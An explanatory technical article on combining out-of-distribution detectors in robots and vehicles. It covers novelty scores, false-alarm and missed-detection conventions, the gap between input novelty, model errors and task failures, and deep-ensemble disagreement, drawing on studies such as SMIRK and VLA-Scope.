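# Combining out-of-distribution detectors in robots and vehicles: novelty scores, false alarms and missed detections

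## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a robot or vehicle

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs beside a machine-learning model and checks whether each new input resembles the data used to train and calibrate the model. An input from the same distribution as that data is in-distribution (ID), and any other input is out-of-distribution. The detector gives each input a novelty score, which should be higher the less the input resembles the training and calibration data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In a robot, car or drone, the alarm triggers a fallback, such as braking, landing, switching to another controller or asking a person for help.

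Neural networks need an out-of-distribution detector because they return an answer for any input of the right format, and they can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when the input is unfamiliar. No detector catches every kind of unfamiliar input, so engineers often run several kinds and combine their outputs into one novelty score or one alarm. How well the combination works depends on what each detector measures and how people count its errors.

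### From camera image to brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a small pedestrian emergency-braking system with unusually complete documentation. It runs only in a driving simulator. A radar scans the road ahead. When it finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for pedestrians. If the network finds one, the same image goes to an OOD detector. The car brakes, at full power, only if the detector raises no alarm and a final set of rules finds the object physically plausible, which excludes, for example, a pedestrian in mid-air.

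The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, here by about 97%, into a small set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Borg and colleagues trained it on simulated road scenes, so it rebuilds similar scenes well and others less well. The novelty score is the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. They set the threshold at 0.004, where the detector rejected roughly as many validation images as there were outliers among them. Once flagged, an object stays flagged, whatever later images show. The detector is off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results on close-up images were highly unreliable.

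When the out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm, SMIRK does not brake automatically. This keeps the car from braking hard for a traffic cone, and the human driver can still brake for a real pedestrian. A false alarm in SMIRK therefore leaves a person on the road without automatic braking, whereas a false alarm in a robot that stops after every alarm may only delay the robot.

### The approved conditions and the training data

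The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers specify and approve a system. SMIRK's covers only single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Training data never completely cover even a domain this small.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses nested regions to show the gaps in what a model can handle. W is everything the system could meet. C is the part of W inside the operational design domain, and M is the part of C that the model covers. B consists of pockets within M where the model fails because of its structure or training. The review's example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign falls outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a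 few training images may fall in C but outside M. A sign that the model failed to learn because the training settings favoured the best overall score falls in B.

The review counts all three signs as OOD. Under the narrower definition, only inputs from outside the training distribution are OOD, so the sign in B is a familiar input that the model gets wrong. A detector that measures only resemblance to the training data has no basis for flagging it.

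SMIRK's test results quantify the gap between C and M. Its operational design domain includes adults in casual and business clothes, children and road workers. The development data contained only three human figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes. Engineers from outside the development team tested the system on a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Without the OOD detector, the pedestrian network missed the pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images within 50 metres, or 0.18%. With the detector added, the misses rose to 2,927, or 3.2%. In the 2,762 additional misses, the network had found the pedestrian but the detector rejected the result. The construction worker appeared in 2,546 of these images. His work clothes are the likely cause, but the counts alone cannot prove it, because the other two test figures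 were also absent from the development data.

Whether these alarms were false depends on what the input is compared with. The construction worker is unfamiliar relative to the training data, so by that standard the alarm is correct. But the operational design domain includes people like him, for whom the car should brake, and the pedestrian network had recognised him, so by that standard the alarm is false. A change in the inputs that the model still handles correctly is called a benign shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a ground robot whose training images came from buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under black ceilings, but neural networks often become highly uncertain there.

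The choice of test images matters just as much. On the developers' own test set, which showed two other figures, the detector had rejected only 20 of 57,877 correct pedestrian detections within 50 metres, about 0.03%. On the independent test set, the same detector with the same threshold rejected 3.2%, a share about ninety times as high. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the population of inputs as well as the detector.

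The detector rejected every cube and pyramid in the independent test and cut wrong pedestrian detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. Without it, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit of one wrong detection per thousand images. Even with the extra misses, the system stayed under its limit of 7% missed pedestrians.

### Kinds of shift

A covariate shift changes how familiar things look. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, fog changes how a pedestrian looks, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". Hodge and colleagues list several causes: a blurred camera or a loosening mount, more rain than the designers planned for, training data that over-represent some conditions, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

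A semantic shift introduces classes that were missing from the model's training data, such as a new road sign. The review uses the term more broadly, for any change in the labels or their meaning. This includes concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes because people have redefined a category. A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, because their distribution has not changed.

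The right fallback depends on why the input is unfamiliar, since cleaning the lens may fix a blurred sign but won't help with an unknown one. Changes also happen at different speeds. The lights in a warehouse fail in an instant, while the plants around a farm robot grow over weeks, and a detector that checks single images can miss such a slow change.

Researchers also distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data and are harder to detect, from far-OOD inputs, which clearly differ from it. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) follow the usual benchmark practice for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They use photographs from the similar CIFAR-100 set as a near-OOD test and handwritten digits as a far-OOD test. The near/far distinction is separate from the one between semantic and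 covariate shift, although the York review at one point pairs "near" with semantic shift and "far" with covariate shift. For example, light mist is a covariate shift that barely alters an image, and an overturned lorry can be a semantic shift that clearly differs from the training data.

### Families of detector

Most detectors start from numbers that the model already computes. A classifier produces one number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Just before the logits, the network computes the feature vector h, a longer list of numbers that summarises the input.

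The softmax score is 1 − max pₖ, so an input scores as more novel when the model's highest class probability is lower. The energy score is −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. It keeps information about the overall size of the logits, which softmax normalization removes. Both scores require almost no computation and no access to the training data, but, as Pasarkar and Dieng point out, they do not account for how the features of the training data are distributed.

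Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's feature vector h lies from the training classes. Engineers compute the mean feature vector μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that records how far the training features spread in each direction. The score is the smallest value of (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) over the classes, so a deviation raises the score more in a direction where the training features vary little. The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, which may not be true of the real features.

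Nearest-neighbour detectors do not make this assumption. They store the feature vectors of training examples and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest stored vector, where the engineer chooses k. They must search the stored vectors for every input, which can be slow on a robot's computer.

Density models estimate the probability density of the input, p(x), or of its features, and use −log p as the score. Gaussian mixtures and normalising flows (networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one) are density models. Reconstruction models, such as SMIRK's autoencoder, use the error in rebuilding the input as the score. Hodge and colleagues note that reconstruction error is less accurate for inputs at the boundary of the training distribution, and that accuracy improves when the detector combines it with a Mahalanobis distance in the autoencoder's compressed space.

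Random network distillation uses two networks, f and g. The first, f, has fixed random weights, and engineers train g to reproduce its output on the training data. The score for an input x is the squared difference ‖g(x) − f(x)‖², which is low for inputs like those in the training data and tends to be higher for others.

The York review also classifies detectors by their relation to the model. A filter is part of the model and uses its internal features, which saves computation but makes the detector's performance depend on the model's. A wrapper is a separate algorithm around the model, so its output is more independent, but it takes more computation. Combining two filters on the same model may therefore leave both with the model's blind spots.

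### Counting the errors

Suppose that engineers test a detector on 1,000 ID images and 200 OOD images, with these invented results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| OOD images | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, here 50 / 1,000 = 5%. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, 120 / 200 = 60%, and the missed-detection rate is the remaining 40%. Lowering the threshold on the novelty score can raise the false-alarm rate and the detection rate but never reduce them.

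AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates OOD from ID inputs across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The example has 200,000 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image, and AUROC is the share in which the OOD image scores higher, counting each tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

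In Pasarkar and Dieng's tests on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a detector's AUROC depended heavily on the test images. A nearest-neighbour detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 across three networks on images of textures, the best of the twelve detectors they compared. On a near-OOD set called SSB-Hard, its average fell to 0.57, little better than chance, while the plain softmax score reached 0.71. Reporting a single AUROC for each detector would hide this reversal, which is a good part of the case for using more than one detector.

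An engineer cannot set the threshold from AUROC. ID data are plentiful and OOD data are scarce, so engineers usually fix the false-alarm rate on a calibration set of held-out ID inputs and accept the resulting detection rate. Conformal p-values, which rank a new score among the calibration scores, refine this procedure. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, explain why engineers cannot fix the missed-detection rate in the same way. The OOD inputs that arrive after deployment can differ from any sample collected beforehand, so a missed-detection rate measured on that sample is not guaranteed to hold in deployment.

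Papers on image classification usually call ID inputs "positive", which makes their error rates easy to misread. The "true positive rate" (TPR) is the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts, and a "false positive" is an OOD input that it wrongly accepts. A commonly reported figure, "FPR at 95% TPR" or FPR95, is therefore the share of OOD inputs missed when the detector flags 5% of familiar ones. The detector in the table above would have an FPR95 of 40%, although its false-alarm rate is 5%.

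Vishwakarma and colleagues state this convention in formulas. They report that thresholds at 95% TPR can lead to false positive rates of 60 to 96% on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, meaning that the detectors missed 60 to 96% of the OOD images. Their own method keeps the "FPR" at or below 5%, which limits missed detections, not false alarms. Hodge and colleagues use the opposite convention when they discuss metrics, counting an ID input classified as OOD as a false positive. In Borg and colleagues' tables, the positives are pedestrians, so a "false positive" is a wrong pedestrian detection and is not directly related to OOD alarms.

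Pasarkar and Dieng define FPR@95 without saying which class is positive. Their best average on ImageNet, 39%, could mean either that the detector misses 39% of OOD images while flagging 5% of familiar ones, or that it flags 39% of familiar images while catching 95% of OOD ones. A robot that had to stop at each alarm might be usable in the first case but hardly in the second. AUROC avoids the ambiguity because swapping the two classes and reversing the score doesn't change its value.

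## Unfamiliar inputs, model errors and task failures

Whether SMIRK's alarms on the construction worker were right depends on what engineers want the detector to flag. There are three candidates:

- Input novelty: the input does not come from the distribution behind the training data.
- Model error: the model gives a wrong answer for the input.
- Task failure: the system as a whole will crash, drop the object or otherwise fail at its task.

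Unfamiliar inputs, model errors and task failures often occur together, because models tend to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs and errors can cause the task to fail. But a model can also be right about an input unlike its training data, wrong about a familiar one, or wrong in a way that doesn't affect the task.

### Four cases

Crossing familiarity with the outcome gives four cases:

| | Handled well | Handled badly |
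|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | *Driving:* a car's network correctly reads a common speed-limit sign in daylight. *Manipulation:* a robot arm picks up a cup from a position that its training covered. | *Driving:* the network misreads a common type of sign that it never learned properly. *Manipulation:* the arm reaches for the same cup in the same position, and the cup slips. |
| **Unfamiliar** | *Driving:* SMIRK's network finds the construction worker, although its development data contained none. *Manipulation:* the arm grasps the cup securely after someone has rearranged the table. | *Driving:* a network trained on European signs gives a Chinese sign a European meaning. *Manipulation:* someone has moved the camera, and the arm closes its gripper beside the cup. |

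A novelty detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones (the rows of this table), but the people in the car care whether the system handles those inputs well (the columns). At least for robot arms, unfamiliar inputs often do not lead to failure. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on ten simulated tasks. The tests altered the background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout or starting pose of the robot. Of the 1,400 altered runs, 751 succeeded and 649 failed. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for a changed layout to 77.5% for a changed camera. A detector that recognised every altered input would have raised an alarm on all 1,400 runs, including the 751 that succeeded.

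*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) sorts robot runs into the same four cases to check whether a score rises more with failure than with novelty.

### A perfect novelty detector

How many model errors would a novelty detector catch if it never made a mistake about novelty? Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, answered this by simulation. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

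D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The model's scope, D_f, is the set of inputs x for which the model's answer f(x) matches the correct answer Ω(x). Inputs outside D_f are out-of-model-scope. A perfect error detector flags exactly these inputs, and a perfect novelty detector exactly those outside the in-distribution set. D_f changes whenever engineers retrain or replace the model, while the in-distribution set depends only on the task and the training data.

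Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, as familiar data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained classes that the network had never learned, three contained familiar images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those. They counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

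For new classes, the median share of errors caught across the 18 experiments was below 0.93, so more than 7% of errors raised no alarm in at least half of the experiments. The shares caught were even lower for altered and adversarial images.

The simulated detector also raised alarms on images that the network classified correctly. This cannot happen with new classes, for which a classifier has no correct label, but it happened often with the other kinds of OOD image. For example, one network classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 80.4% after the researchers doubled the brightness, and 55.2% after they tripled it, the level used in the experiments. A perfect novelty detector would reject all the images at triple brightness, including the 55.2% that the network still got right. Guérin and colleagues also point out that there is no natural brightness boundary beyond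 which an image becomes OOD, so even the "perfect" detector depends on where the experimenters set it.

### Why the missed errors are on familiar inputs

The simulated detector flags every OOD image, so any error that it misses must be on a familiar one. For new classes, a short calculation shows how large the gap is. Let q be the share of test images that show new classes, and e the network's error rate on familiar images. Every image of a new class produces an error, and the detector catches all of these. It catches none of the errors on familiar images. The share of errors caught is therefore:

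q / (q + (1 − q)e)

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) used networks from the same source and reported accuracies of 92 to 93% on CIFAR-10, 88 to 89% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-100. If half the test images show new classes, those images account for about 93% of all errors when the network misclassifies 7% of the known-class images, and about 79% when it misclassifies 27%. Errors on known classes are enough to explain the result.

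The result also depends heavily on the test. New kinds of object rarely make up half of what a vehicle encounters on a drive. With q at 1% and the same 7% error rate, a perfect novelty detector would catch only about 13% of the errors. If the error rate were 0.1% instead, it would catch about 91%. The median of 0.93 therefore does not indicate how well a detector would work on a particular vehicle, but even a perfect novelty detector will miss some errors if the model is sometimes wrong about familiar inputs.

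Such mistakes can happen because a familiar input is ambiguous, or because it is rare enough that the training set hardly covers it. A network can even fail on the images it was trained on, which are the most familiar inputs of all. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

Guérin and colleagues used this to improve a detector called Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the training images' features and flags any input that falls outside them. They left out the misclassified training images, which shrank the boxes. The average share of errors caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of alarms raised on real errors stayed at about 0.68. Leaving those images out makes sense only if the goal is to detect model errors, because the images still belong to the training distribution.

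The best detector also depends on whether the target is OOD inputs or model errors, so an engineer who wants to catch errors cannot rely on an OOD benchmark alone to choose one. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios, and Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of model errors but not the largest share of OOD images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites studies in which methods designed for OOD detection generally did worse at finding model errors.

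One response is to define OOD relative to the model. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) starts from the joint distribution of training inputs and the model's answers to them. A new case is OOD if its input and true label do not fit that distribution. This covers both unfamiliar inputs and inputs whose true label the model fails to predict. But nobody knows the true label while the robot is running. If engineers substitute the model's answer, and the model was right about nearly all its training data, the definition no longer depends on the model. Magesh and colleagues conclude that a detector needs further signals from inside the network, such as intermediate features.

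### The system-level view

A robot can complete its task despite many model errors. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that roboticists should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the decisions of the whole system. Their main example is a delivery drone whose vision network fails to detect some objects. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree. A detector that measures only novelty might flag the bird but not the tree.

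How much harm an error does also depends on the state of the drone. At high speed, one missed detection can make it impossible to avoid an obstacle. In other conditions, the system may tolerate an occasional miss but not a long run of them. Classifier benchmarks usually treat images as independent, but a drone that flies into the night will have the same trouble in image after image. A drone can also create unfamiliar situations through its own decisions, for example when engineers collect training data with a slow, cautious drone and then let it fly aggressively.

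Sinha and colleagues use the term functional uncertainty for doubt about whether a particular model will perform well on a particular input. The measure of performance can be general, such as the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, or specific to the task, such as how well the drone lands. They consider estimating this uncertainty necessary but not sufficient, because engineers must also work out how it affects the drone's actions and check that the fallback does not create a new danger, such as landing the drone on a busy road.

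Their paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiments. Later work shows that the idea is attractive but difficult to carry out. *InFeR* (2025), a study of robots that navigate by camera, compares a detector of task-relevant novelty with one based on reconstruction error. The reconstruction detector responded to fine visual detail wherever it occurred and predicted failures that did not happen.

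Zhu and colleagues predicted the outcome of each run. Their system checks the first image and instruction for novelty. If it raises an alarm, it classifies the type of change and, as the arm moves, uses the arm's commands and the model's internal features to update an estimate of the risk of failure. After 60 actions, in runs of up to 220, the estimate distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.79 without the internal features. Tested on its own, the predictor therefore provided information that a novelty alarm does not.

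But the system estimates risk only when the novelty check raises an alarm, so failures on familiar inputs go unexamined. The check also missed about 15% of the altered inputs overall and 39% of those with a changed layout. Guérin and colleagues found the same problem with classification errors instead of task failures.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that some faults do not correspond to any possible input to the model. A failing processor could be one such fault. The paper recommends three complementary kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, the second whether the input is OOD, and the third whether the model's internal states or outputs look abnormal.

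### Why engineers still look for novelty

The main obstacle to building detectors for errors and failures directly is a shortage of examples. Römer and colleagues point out that a robot often cannot produce failures for training without endangering itself and its surroundings, and that its possible failures are too varied to collect and label. Ordinary operation also yields few examples. Sinha and colleagues observe that a system reliable enough for the public rarely fails as a whole, even if its learned parts often make errors. A drone that saves data only after an incident will therefore save very little.

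A novelty detector can be trained without examples of failure. Römer and colleagues trained and calibrated theirs on as few as ten successful runs for each real-world task. Zhu and colleagues needed failures to train their failure predictor, and could safely collect 649 of them from a simulated arm. They tested the predictor on tasks that were not in its training data, but the changes came from the same seven categories as in training, so the test did not measure how well it handles other kinds of change.

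Setting a threshold is difficult even with some errors to learn from. Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by maximising F1, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold made the detector reject every test image. They attributed this to an imbalance between right and wrong answers in the tuning data. A good classifier makes few errors on familiar images, but adding OOD images can make errors outnumber correct answers. They then tried rebalancing the data and replacing F1 with another measure.

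An error predictor may also fail on the inputs that a novelty detector is meant to catch. Many predictors rely on the model's confidence, which is often misplaced on OOD data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs. Low confidence means that the model cannot decide between its labels, which does not show whether any of them applies.

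However, the same argument counts against many novelty detectors, which also rely on features that the model learned for another purpose. In one test, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance of the features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had never needed to tell dogs from cats. There are therefore better reasons to try to detect novelty than to rely on the detectors available for it.

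Because both kinds of score have these weaknesses, it is reasonable to use them together. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a model's answer only if a familiarity score and a confidence score each pass a threshold. They show that a change that improves the detection of OOD images can also make confidence a worse guide to errors on familiar ones. Training a network with CutMix, which pastes pieces of images together, had both effects. Adding a novelty score to the confidence score helped considerably with far-OOD images but only slightly with near-OOD ones.

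The size of these gains should be treated with some caution because the main measure is calculated with the best pair of thresholds for each test set, so a pair can never do worse than the best single threshold. In practice, an engineer has to fix both thresholds before the OOD inputs arrive.

### What counts as a false alarm

Each target gives "false alarm" and "missed detection" a different meaning:

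| Target | False alarm | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| Input novelty | Alarm on an ID input | No alarm on an OOD input |
| Model error | Alarm on an input that the model gets right | No alarm on an input that it gets wrong |
| Task failure | Alarm during a run that would have succeeded | No alarm during a run that fails |

SMIRK's alarms on the construction worker were correct if the detector was meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, but false if it was meant to flag model errors. If it was meant to flag task failures, the alarms were false whenever the car would have braked in time without the alarm.

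Even when the inputs have not shifted, a detector's false-alarm rate can depend on whether it is judged on detecting unfamiliar inputs or model errors. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a detector that records which patterns of neuron activity occur in training and flags new ones. It flagged 4.58% of traffic signs from the familiar distribution. All of these flags were false alarms if the detector is judged on novelty. But the network had misclassified 54.54% of the flagged signs, so if the detector is judged on model errors, its false alarms came to only 2.1% of all inputs.

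Researchers do not always count errors in a way that matches their stated goal. Li, Sha and colleagues want their system to reject both OOD inputs and familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. Yet they count every rejected familiar input as a "false reject", even when the model's answer was wrong.

Task failures are hard to measure when an alarm stops the robot, because nobody can observe whether the run would have succeeded. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting each run finish and checking afterwards when the alarm would have sounded, as Zhu and colleagues did. This is safe in simulation, but on a real road it would mean ignoring alarms that may be correct.

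A low false-alarm rate for one target, such as unfamiliar inputs, does not guarantee a low rate for another, such as task failures. The novelty detector in *VLA-Scope* flagged only 6.2% of familiar inputs. It also flagged all 200 inputs with a changed camera, but 22.5% of those runs succeeded and would count as false alarms if the target were task failure.

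## Disagreement among copies of a model as a novelty score

Engineers can also measure novelty by training several copies of a model and comparing their predictions. If the predictions for an input differ widely, the training data probably did not determine the answer, so this spread can serve as a novelty score. Researchers call a set of independently trained neural networks a deep ensemble, and each network in it a member.

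A deep ensemble yields one disagreement score, however many copies of the model it contains, and engineers can combine that score with those of other detectors. In an ensemble of detectors, by contrast, each member has its own novelty score and measures something different, such as reconstruction error or Mahalanobis distance.

### Why copies agree on familiar inputs

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). Engineers train each network separately on the same data, from different random starting weights and usually with the data in a different random order. In operation, every network receives the same input, and the system averages their predictions. Training pushes the networks towards the correct answers on the training data, so they largely agree there. On other inputs, nothing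 forces them to agree, and each network's answer depends partly on its random starting weights.

Suppose, for example, that each copy of a small model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that x₂ is zero in every training example. The weight w₂ then has no effect on the training error, so training leaves it at its random starting value. The copies all learn the same w₁ but keep different values of w₂, so their predictions agree when x₂ is zero and differ more the further x₂ is from zero. If the starting values have variance α², the predictions have variance α²x₂². *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the general form, α²‖P_N x‖², where P_N x is the part of the input that lies in directions absent from the training data.

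The formula also shows two weaknesses. The engineer chooses α, so the size of the disagreement is meaningful only when compared with the disagreement on familiar inputs. And if all the members of this small model start from the same weights, they keep the same w₂ and agree on every input, however unfamiliar. Large networks are less predictable. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble never compares an input with the training data, so engineers have to test whether its members diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

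### Measuring the disagreement

When the model predicts a number, the usual score is the variance of the members' predictions. If member m of M predicts μₘ(x) and the average prediction is μ̄(x), the score is:

s²(x) = (1 / (M − 1)) Σₘ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

Suppose three members predict how far a pedestrian will be from the kerb. Predictions of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres have a variance of 0.01 m², while predictions of 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 metres have the same average but a variance of 1 m². Some networks also predict the variance of the noise in the true value. The average of these noise variances across the members estimates the noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), and the variance of the members' predicted distances estimates the uncertainty due to limited knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

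For classification, the calculation uses entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is zero when the model is certain and 1 bit when it finds two classes equally likely. The disagreement score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

D(x) = H(p̄) − (1 / M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

This invented example has three members and two classes, "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The second column lists each member's probability for "pedestrian".

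| Image | Members | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The average prediction is the same for images B and C, so a softmax score calculated from it cannot distinguish them, but the disagreement score can. Every member's prediction for B is uncertain, whereas the predictions for C differ because the members have learned different things. But the disagreement score for A is zero whether or not the image really shows a pedestrian.

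### A simulated pedestrian crossing

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) used disagreement to decide when a simulated car should stop relying on its predictions about a pedestrian. Ten small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, receive the pedestrian's last 14 positions and predict the next one. The researchers trained them on recordings of real people crossing a road. Each position has two coordinates, so a covariance matrix describes the spread of the ten predictions. The novelty score is the largest singular value of this matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the predictions differ most.

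They set the threshold using one held-out data point from each of 100 recorded walks, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 4%. When there is no alarm, the car plans its path around the ensemble's average prediction. After an alarm, it switches to a reachability-based controller, which ignores the prediction and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 m/s. The detector runs again each time the car replans, so a false alarm can end at the next replan.

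In ten simulations, the pedestrian crossed normally. In another ten, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car to force a collision. The detector raised a false alarm in 12 of 270 checks on normal walking (4.4%). After the pedestrian began to run, the detector raised an alarm in 210 of 230 checks (91.3%).

All 20 missed detections came in the first two checks after the change. Because ten runs included a change, the detector must have missed both checks in every one of them and raised its first alarm at the third. The car replanned about every 0.2 seconds, so the alarm came roughly half a second late, or about five metres of travel at the car's starting speed of 10 m/s. This delay is more informative than the detection rate, because longer simulations would have raised the rate even if the detector had reacted no faster. The delay may come from the input, because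 the 14 positions span about 0.6 seconds and just after the change still consist mostly of normal walking.

With the detector, the car avoided the running pedestrian in every trial. A version that always trusted the ensemble did not avoid the pedestrian every time, and one that always used the cautious controller avoided collisions but consistently failed to reach its destination. When the pedestrian behaved normally, the car got past in 60% of trials with the detector and 70% with the ensemble alone. The test is encouraging but small, with one pedestrian and one kind of unfamiliar behaviour.

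Contreras and colleagues also tried a similar score on Trajectron++, a large model that predicts several alternative paths. They trained only one copy and measured the uncertainty across its alternatives. The score rose less clearly for unusual behaviour than it had with the ten networks. They suggest this is because Trajectron++'s training encourages its alternatives to differ, whereas training makes the members of an ensemble more likely to agree on familiar data. When they flagged any trajectory with at least one score above the threshold, they raised false alarms on 13.9% of 6,230 normal trajectories and missed 8.3% of 230 altered ones.

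### Robot policies with several right answers

Disagreement is harder to interpret when several actions are correct. A robot arm might pass an obstacle on either side, so two copies can choose different movements without either being uncertain. Many recent robot policies, the models that choose a robot's actions, use flow matching, which turns random numbers into a sequence of movements step by step. A network calculates the direction and size of each step, together called the velocity.

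Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare the velocities instead of the finished movements. They follow one copy's path from noise to action, calculate both copies' velocities at points along it, and add up the squared differences. Their method rests on an equation for two exact velocity fields u¹ and u²:

KL(p¹ ‖ p²) = ∫₀¹ (s / (1 − s)) E‖u¹(xₛ) − u²(xₛ)‖² ds

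The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. On the right, s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action, so differences near the end count most. The score therefore compares the whole range of actions each copy might choose.

Training several large policies from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers fine-tuned one pre-trained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. They then checked whether the score was higher on tasks where the policy succeeded less often. For three policies, the rank correlations between the score and failure were 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44. When they compared the copies' finished actions instead, the correlations were 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12.

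They also tested the score as a failure detector, setting thresholds from 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on a real arm. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Chance performance is 50%. Velocity disagreement averaged 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative, a density model of the robot's observations.

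Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The disagreement score raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the density model and 54% for random network distillation. It was better at ignoring benign shifts, but it probably missed more failures than the density model. If these averages cover the same runs as the balanced accuracies, disagreement caught about 63% of failures and the density model about 70%.

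Römer and colleagues also used disagreement to choose which tasks a person should demonstrate next. After 150 demonstrations on three real-world tasks, the policy succeeded in 47% of cases, at least eight percentage points more than with the other selection methods they tried on the real arm.

### When all the copies are wrong together

Members of a deep ensemble usually share their training data and architecture, so they can make the same mistakes. If every copy of the European sign reader misread a Chinese sign in the same way, their disagreement would be close to zero and no alarm would sound.

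Young constructs a worst case of this problem. All the training examples come from one situation, and the answer in a second situation depends on a hidden fact that those examples contain no information about. More of the same data cannot reduce the uncertainty, though a single example from the second situation could remove it. Young proves that for some kinds of training, such as training one predictor across many datasets, the members converge on the same prediction, so their disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same. An ordinary deep ensemble trained on one dataset is closer to the small model above, where disagreement responds to new directions in the input but its size depends on the random start.

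The most direct evidence on image classifiers comes from *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022). They split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the variance between them. If disagreement provides information about novelty that average uncertainty doesn't, the variance should be higher on shifted images than on familiar images with the same average uncertainty.

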